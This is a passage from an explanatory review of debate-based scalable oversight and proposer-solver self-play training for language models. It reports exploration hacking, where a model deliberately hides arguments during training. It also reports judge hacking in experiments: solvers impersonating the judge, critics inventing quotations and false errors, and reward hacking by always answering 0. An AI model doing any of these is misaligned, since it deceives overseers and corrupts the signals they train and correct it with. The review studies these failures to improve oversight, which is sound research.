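The fourth claim allows the other three to be imperfect. Suppose it takes ten bad actions to sabotage a paper, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and 0.1% of its actions are bad. The agent then averages one bad action per run. If errors are independent, about one run in 9 million will contain ten or more. But the average would be the same if every tenth run contained ten bad actions and the rest contained none. Coverage gaps could well produce this pattern, because a policy that mishandles a situation once is likely to mishandle it again. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has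 the worst possible effect, and resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up across runs, but neither prevents errors from clustering within a run.

### Missing an argument by chance or on purpose

Suppose a winning counterargument has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in any debate. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never comes up, in which case training never rewards it. More debates would help, since the argument would come up about ten times in 10 million. More randomness in what the debaters say might help too.

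A model could also avoid the argument deliberately, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model that can tell it is in training can keep a behaviour from becoming stronger by not showing it. Their example is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. Running more debates may not help, because the model can recognise the argument each time and leave it out. Go offers no precedent for this, since a Go network receives only the state of the game and no information about its own training.

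An exploration guarantee would cover both cases, because it concerns whether the model is missing out on high rewards, not why. Buhl and colleagues see this as an advantage over trying to detect scheming, which is hard to define. They say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, but they have several ideas:

- Train another model to predict how much extra reward further exploration would bring.
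- Sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much the trained model should have been able to find.
- Examine the network's internal structure for signs that some missing training data would have an unusually large effect.
- Study models built to under-explore, and find out which techniques force them to explore.
- Freeze Alice, continue training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

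The last idea is an exploiter test, so, as in games, a failure by Bob would prove little. Unlike a Go exploiter, Bob may also deliberately avoid the same arguments as Alice if they come from the same model. The trusted model may be too weak to find what a more capable model leaves out. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new methods for looking inside the network.

### When nobody can afford the refutation

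In a coverage gap, Bob has enough computation to find the refutation, but training has never led him to try it. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, by contrast, Alice's argument contains a flaw, and both debaters may know that it does, but locating it would take more computation than either has.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime, though it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The general proof from 2018 avoids this problem because it assumes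 the debaters have unlimited computing power.

More exploration would not help Bob, because any refutation would take more computation than he has. According to the prover-estimator paper, obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, the safety case and the prover-estimator paper, thinks that oversight experiments since then have been too weak statistically to detect such arguments.

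Prover-estimator debate relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. Bob instead gives the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false but that he doesn't know which, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice says that 90% is too low for a particular claim. Alice gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since Alice can't locate the false claim either, the average gain is

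0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, and Bob never has to accept that the number is prime. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob can keep the reward for wrong answers low without needing much more computation than Alice. The bound on that computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per step, so each step can contain only a few claims.

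The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. It requires honest arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about the individual claims cast only a small doubt on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, that majority remains even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A proof whose ten steps must all hold is less stable, because a 5% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the result. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from an obfuscated false one, so it rejects both.

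Prover-estimator debate thus addresses obfuscation but not coverage gaps. Its theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, and that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first. The paper's advice on training assumes methods that converge to such an equilibrium. The paper also suggests that developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had succeeded. This check works only if Bob is as good as the theorem requires, because Alice could also earn a high reward if Bob has never learned to doubt certain kinds of claim.

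The reward for honesty may also be too small to affect training. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its claims and d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4, as in the drug example, and five levels, the guaranteed average is 1/4,096. Rewards in a single debate can be thousands of times larger, so random variation could easily hide an average this small.

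### How far the comparison with Go holds

Irving and colleagues describe Go as a kind of debate. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy of AlphaZero can answer it, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. AlphaZero's success gave the researchers some confidence that debate could work at a superhuman level. By the same comparison, KataGo's later defeats are a reason for caution.

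As in Go, training can try only a tiny share of the possibilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 strings of 100 pieces, far more than the decision points in Go, although almost all of the strings are nonsense. If the two debaters are copies of one model, they are also likely to overlook the same things. Debaters will also tend to choose familiar kinds of argument if they are good at them, which leaves unusual ones unpractised, much as circular groups were in Go.

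But a language model starts with far more knowledge than KataGo, which began from random play. Before its first debate, it has been trained on an enormous range of human arguments, including refutations of many common mistakes. Human games helped AlphaStar a great deal, and human writing could do the same for debaters. This advantage is probably smallest on questions too hard for people to judge, where debate matters most, because fewer people will have written down the refutations.

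KataGo was also frozen while its exploiter trained, whereas the debaters in the safety case keep learning. If Bob points out a new kind of error, the next update can start to correct it. KataGo's later training did the same for known attacks but did not stop new ones. Continued training corrects only the errors that debates expose. If Bob misses a flaw and the judge accepts the wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely.

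A more basic difference is that ordinary research can tolerate rare errors. An exploiter searches for KataGo's worst positions and returns to them in every game. Developers with ordinary research questions are not looking for the worst possible question, so a flaw that affects one question in 100,000 may hardly matter to them. The average error rate is a better measure for them than exploitability. This protection weakens if the system can bring about the situations in which it fails, and a research agent chooses many of its own steps. Buhl and colleagues also say that their argument does not work where a few errors could do great harm.

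Debate has a less reliable reward than Go, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while a debater wins by persuading the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this a fundamental tension, because rewards for persuasion may not favour the truth. Better exploration makes a Go program stronger, but it can also make a debater better at judge hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward.

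The digit experiment shows the problem on a small scale. The judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits when it saw random pixels, but when the debaters searched for the best pixels, the successful lies were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. More search would not have helped the honest side in such cases, because the rules excluded the evidence it needed. Human judges have weaknesses too, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

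Researchers disagree about whether anyone can solve these problems in time. Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at a conference in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky says he suspects that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signals strong disagreement. Irving is optimistic about what research could achieve, but in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, which Reed summarises, he says that nobody has a strong argument that AI companies' plans will work. UK AISI likewise says that its safety case is not very strong with current techniques.

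The best argument that training will find honest play is that Bob doesn't need every refutation. A false answer usually conflicts with many facts, and Bob has to expose only one conflict. Suppose training has missed 80% of all refutations, but a typical lie can be refuted in 20 ways. If the misses are independent, Bob will be unable to refute about 1% of lies (0.8^20).

The best reply is that Alice doesn't choose lies at random. Training rewards the lies that work, so it steers Alice towards that 1%, just as KataGo's exploiter found the circular attack among a vast number of losing strategies. If the debaters are copies of one model, the gaps won't be independent either. Each successful lie does give Bob a chance to learn, because he loses the debate and will get more reward once he tries something that works. So honest play will win only if Bob finds new refutations about as fast as Alice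 finds new lies, and the equilibrium argument doesn't show that he will.

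## What experiments with trained debaters show

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an early experiment in training language models to debate. Its debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. The researchers assigned the sides, so debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That design can show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether training leads a debater to choose the right answer. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on the second issue.

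### Mathematics with and without a critic

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them alone, and Alice began slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers did not use the correct answers in debate training, because they wanted to imitate tasks where nobody knows them. They used the answers only to measure progress on held-out problems.

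They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, Alice trained on the judge's verdicts without Bob. In the other, Alice earned a reward for matching the true answer, which gives a rough ceiling. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

A gain of two points is small, and the 45% is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. The same gain would have closed 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

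More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob but fell without him as training went on, even though the reward kept rising. A developer who lacks the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The judge's reliability followed a similar pattern, declining steadily without Bob and holding up for much longer with Bob. Kenton and colleagues measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. If Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of the right solutions and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.73. If Alice then learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might accept 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The coefficient would drop to 0.34, while Alice's average reward would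 rise from 0.75 to 0.94.

Without Bob, Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't learn to impersonate them when trained with Bob, but still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

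Tricks of this kind also transfer easily to new problems. When Alice trained on the judge's verdicts, the reward on new problems was close to the reward on the training problems. The gap was much larger when Alice trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training covers judge hacking better than it covers mathematics, because Alice can practise fooling the judge on every problem but can practise a particular piece of mathematics on only some of them.

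### Limiting what the critic can write

Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew long and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post on the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, but left Bob's private reasoning unlimited. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

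Under the limit, Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often conceded. Late in training Bob rarely did, whichever instructions it had, because it was rewarded only for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. Kenton and colleagues can accept some dishonesty from Bob, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. But they acknowledge that the limit may also block substantive criticism. If an error takes 300 words to explain, Bob can't explain it. More training would not fix this, because the limit itself causes it.

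Even a debater who finds an error may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob did reasonably well on new problems when rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones, but progress was slow when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed its first opinion. Better exploration would help little if Bob already knows the refutation and the judge ignores it.

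Alice's rebuttal, the third turn, helped only when the judge was weak. In early tests with the normal judge, it made no improvement. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. This judge's verdicts were least reliable without Bob, more reliable with his critique, and most reliable when Alice also gave a rebuttal. With all three turns, Alice became almost as accurate as with the normal judge and two turns.

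The arguments did not become more honest. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals contained accusations and words in all capitals. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when given a rebuttal, perhaps because the two sides' exaggerations partly cancelled out.

### Frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues also tried using a frozen model as the critic, Bob. In these preliminary runs, Alice did no better than she did without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

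Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then imitated the effect of training by calculating which solution would win if Alice could pick the best of several. Letting Bob also pick the best of ten critiques made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy, so a fixed critic seemed to be enough.

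The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of several solutions to one problem can't teach Alice a habit that carries over to the next problem, but in real training she could gradually learn what a frozen Bob always overlooks, much as KataGo's exploiter learned what frozen KataGo overlooked. Neither team tested this explanation, and the evidence for both results is thin. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their frozen critics, and Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

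On these problems, adding a critic reduced judge hacking in coding and formal proof. Adding a rebuttal then improved accuracy further in coding and visual puzzles, but reduced it in formal proof. So the value of an extra turn varies with the task as well as the judge.

### Matches between neighbouring checkpoints

A steady win rate in self-play can't show whether debaters are still learning, because Alice and Bob may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which they matched each saved version (checkpoint) of Alice with Bob from the same point in training, from 5% earlier and from 5% later.

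Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob held the same Alice to fewer wins for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. This fits the accuracy results, which also levelled off at around 40%, and is fairly good evidence that training had stabilised.

Playing checkpoints against each other can't reveal a strategy that none of them tries. Suppose Alice often misuses a certain theorem, and a single sentence would expose the mistake, but no version of Bob has raised that objection. Alice wins these debates against the earlier, current and later Bob. The win rates look stable, just as they do between two rock-paper-scissors players who both always play paper. A new Bob, trained from a different starting point against the frozen Alice, would be more likely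 to find the objection.

Comparing each checkpoint only with its neighbours also makes slow cycles hard to recognise. If a player drifts from rock to paper to scissors, each checkpoint beats the one just before it, which looks like steady progress. The cycle shows only when scissors plays the much older rock and loses. Kenton and colleagues saw no steady progress in the later part of training, so a large cycle is unlikely, but noise could hide a weak one.

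Debaters might also avoid a strategy on purpose. As a mild test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and in some runs also instructed Bob to mislead the judge. Alice's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because right answers earned more reward. With the weakened judge, a Bob told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. They did not test a goal the model had learned, which is probably harder to train away than an instruction. In a 2026 study of deliberate under-exploration in debate, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed its correction.

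### An experiment in which judging got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another 2026 experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

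The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference. According to Kenton and colleagues, the other team's model could solve most of its easier problems before training, and its judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, an honest critic can point out a real error in only five debates and must lose the rest. If 70 are right, it has 30 wrong solutions to practise on. Easy problems therefore give a critic less practice at finding real errors and more reason to learn to make false criticisms.

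The set-ups differed too. Kenton and colleagues think the other team handicapped its model, limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), because the problems were easy. Under such a limit, a model may become more accurate partly by learning to use its tokens better. DeepMind's model could reason at greater length, and its critic had the strict word limit that curbed judge hacking.

The critic hacked the judge in both experiments, although the word limit eventually stopped DeepMind's critic, Bob. The solver's accuracy collapsed at DeepMind but kept rising in the other experiment. A solver can learn from an unfair judge as long as right solutions still get more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it misjudges most right solutions, but a right solution still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If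 the critic wins every debate, all solutions get the same reward and the solver learns nothing useful. This could explain why the same kind of hacking harmed only DeepMind's solver.

Careful reward design doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover-estimator protocol on long-context reasoning tasks. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

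### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves an AI judge's verdicts. Without training any models, they tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. They compared debate with a version where the solver defended its answer and no critic replied. They scored the judge by averaging how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

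Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests that developers should test the critic and the judge separately before training starts.

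In the successful pairs, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rate at which the judge rejected right answers changed little. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the error, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, which matches DeepMind's result with the normal judge.

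The judge's own ability may matter more than the gap in ability between it and the model it judges. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than that model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the effect of this gap by training small models on school-level arithmetic problems, without a critic. The table shows the results after 150 training steps for a model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

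| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before | After | Answers that were right, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% |

When the true answers were the reward, the model stayed at about its original accuracy, so the two declines came from the judges' rewards. In a further comparison, this small model fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge about 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion-parameter model fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over its model. The size of the lead alone therefore did not determine how soon a judge was fooled.

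Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. But Wang cautions that 12 combinations can't formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, which is the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. Size alone is a poor guide to how easily a judge is fooled, since judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely in how far they were eventually fooled.

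### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

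| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Unlike debate, a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

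The contrast with AI judges is less clear than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved, and most of the AI judges already answered so many questions correctly that they had little room to improve. People improved more but still ended up far less accurate than most of the models. When Carro and colleagues instead instructed the AI judges to hold a true or false belief, results varied by model. Among judges assigned a false belief, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told these judges to revise the belief if the debate gave good reasons, so some of their errors may reflect confusion about what to do.

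People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge by repeating early information as an anchor, arguing with fallacies, using needless jargon or writing at greater length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not the side was right. The researchers chose manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at manipulation might have less effect. Speaking order had a larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

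Training with an AI judge tests very little of this, because it rewards whatever persuades that judge. If an argument would convince people of the truth but has no effect on the AI judge, debaters have no reason to learn it. If people have a weakness that the AI judge lacks, training doesn't teach debaters to exploit it or their opponents to defend against it. The opponents' lack of practice would matter if debaters later trained with human judges and began to find such weaknesses.

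Some tricks may work on both AI judges and people. DeepMind's Bob exploited the judge's preference for long text, and in the detective study, longer arguments moved people's verdicts by an estimated 11 points. That estimate is uncertain because few participants saw each style and none of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind plan for an AI model to judge each debate, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol. Human weaknesses would then affect training less directly, but auditors would still have to recognise wrong answers that survived a debate. Kenton and colleagues could recognise them because their mathematics problems had known answers. They expect plausible but bad arguments to be harder to detect where correctness is a matter of judgement.

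Groups of people may be harder to fool. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy after debate reached 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that juries help when their members make fairly independent errors, but can make matters worse when the members share a bias. Debaters with enough practice in front of people might learn to exploit those shared biases.

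None of these results shows how people would respond to trained debaters. DeepMind's debaters argued only before an AI judge, and neither study with human judges trained its debaters. Researchers could test this directly by training debaters before an AI judge, then having them argue, without further training, before people who don't know the answers, and comparing the people's errors with the AI judge's.

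## Self-improvement on problems a model sets itself

In proposer-solver training, the model writes its own questions, whereas the debaters were trained on questions supplied by researchers. Much of the later work builds on two systems from 2025. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, while R-Zero treats the model's most frequent answer as correct.

### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can check

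Each Absolute Zero problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of them hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples. Zhao and colleagues' loop has five steps.

1. Propose. The model sees some of its earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input.
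2. Filter. Python runs the program twice. The problem survives only if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids certain packages that could damage the system.
3. Solve. The same model tries to work out the hidden part.
4. Check. Python tests the answer. If the input was hidden, any input that gives the right output counts.
5. Update. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns most for problems that the solver seldom gets right.

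The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

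Variety in the proposer's prompts seems to have mattered more than training the proposer. In tests on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the overall score by 1.4 points. Removing its earlier problems from its prompts lowered the overall score by 3 points and the mathematics score by about 5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeing those problems helps the proposer cover more of the possible tasks, though they did not measure coverage directly.

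### R-Zero: the most common answer counts as right

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a code checker. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them alternately on mathematics.

1. The proposer writes questions, and the frozen solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.
2. If a share p of the answers match the most common one, the question earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of ten answers match, 0.6 if seven match and 0 if all ten do.
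3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.2 to 54.7. But a fourth round lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 46.5. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Larger models kept improving longer, but all three sizes that Huang, Yu and colleagues followed this far eventually declined.

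### Flawed questions and wrong labels

R-Zero can reward a badly posed question as highly as a hard one. If a question asks for "the small prime number" without saying which, the solver may answer 2 half the time and 3 or 5 otherwise. The proposer then earns the full reward for a question with no right answer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had a stronger model judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid.

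The R-Zero team expected the filter to improve quality, because very low agreement among the solver's answers often means the question is ambiguous. But the filter also discards questions that the solver nearly always answers the same way, and most of those are probably valid. That would explain why filtering made the mixture worse.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and the stronger model had repaired them in the other. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. Invalid questions therefore account for some of the decline, though this comparison doesn't show how much.

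Valid questions can also end up with wrong answers. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, the question passes the filter, and training makes the right answer rarer. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero, and from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for images.

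*SeRL* (2025), which also used majority voting, reports an extreme case. When the researchers removed the difficulty filter, training became prone to reward hacking. In one example, the model worked out the correct answer, (3, π/2), but gave 0 as its final answer. If a solver always answers 0, the majority answer is also 0, so every response earns full reward. This kind of hacking requires only consistent answers, whereas judge hacking in debate exploits another model's errors.

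### The same problem in different words

R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing the wording of questions within a batch. But two questions can be worded differently and still lead to the same pair of equations. For example, one could be about a farm with 10 chickens and rabbits that have 28 legs in total, and the other about a car park with 10 motorcycles and cars that have 28 wheels in total.

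*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition in R-Zero rose during training, both within rounds and between them, while the repetition penalty fell. The penalty did not detect questions that required the same skill but were worded differently. It also did not compare new questions with those from earlier rounds, so the proposer could reuse old material without being penalized.

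Li, Huang and colleagues had a model sort 200 of the filtered fifth-round questions by their underlying task, and the three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero, which groups questions by comparing their wording, split the largest type into 22 groups. The penalty is proportional to group size, so splitting a type this way makes it much weaker. For example, a type that fills 40% of a batch would incur a penalty of 0.4 as one group, but less than 0.02 if split evenly into 22.

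Both teams built replacements that compare the underlying tasks. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program and compares the programs, including those from earlier rounds. R-Quest, built by Li, Huang and colleagues, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each new question with eight others from the batch, and the question gets no reward if any of them is the same type. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is its type, and about a 6% chance if 30% is.

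After ten rounds of training with R-Quest, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 points above its starting level in mathematics, compared with 11.6 points below it after ten rounds with R-Zero. R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds. These results are good evidence that better control of the questions delays or prevents the decline, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Li, He and colleagues report that R-Diverse improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 10 points, from 42.6 to 52.6. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Diverse on the same model, it gained only 3.7 points, from 46.2 to 49.8. R-Quest also isn't entirely self-taught, because its solver learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that a stronger model had labelled.

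Both methods compare new questions only with the model's own, so neither can detect a kind of problem that the proposer has never written. Similarly, PSRO's payoff table contains only strategies it has already found.

Comparing a model's problems with human-written ones gives some idea of what is missing. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. Among models given no examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the most variety, the equivalent of 12 kinds. A collection of 175 human-written tasks had 20. Drawing examples from the whole collection raised the variety of generated tasks to 29. The models were prompted, not trained on their tasks, but the result suggests that a proposer without examples uses only part of the range it could cover.

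### What a filter can and cannot do

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ both in how they filter problems and in how they reward answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately. A proposer wrote Python programs, and a solver predicted their outputs. Some runs rewarded the solver for matching the true output, and others for agreeing with its own other attempts. The filter, when switched on, admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

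They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every accepted program has exactly one whole-number output. The table combines versions that differed only in how the proposer estimated difficulty.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
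| True output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Even the agreement reward worked with the filter on, but without the filter, Python training collapsed whatever the reward. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so the solver no longer learned anything useful from the "true" output. In the tiny language, which rules out such programs, accuracy stayed near its starting level with the true-output reward but still fell with the agreement reward.

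Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results support this for Python, but in the tiny language the reward determined whether training collapsed without a filter. The results are also consistent with R-Zero's decline, because R-Zero filters by agreement and never checks that a question has a definite answer.

A developer who watches only average scores can miss a collapse. When Pu and colleagues let through 40% of the programs that the filter should have rejected, accuracy on predicting outputs dropped to 0.4%. But the average over a broader set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

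The filter also did not maintain a supply of new problems. Late in training with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and then stopped improving. Letting some invalid programs through the filter didn't help.

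Any automatic filter also restricts the kinds of problem a model can practise. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random outputs, although Zhao and colleagues think these would be worth adding. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed self-play research on language models and found it concentrated in fields with checkable answers. They argue that in other fields, such as creative writing, proposers tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones such as subtle metaphors.

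Performance does not always decline within the number of rounds researchers usually run. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds. Some systems also bring in outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and solver to use a search tool, so the problems can draw on facts the model does not already know.

### When exploration prevents collapse

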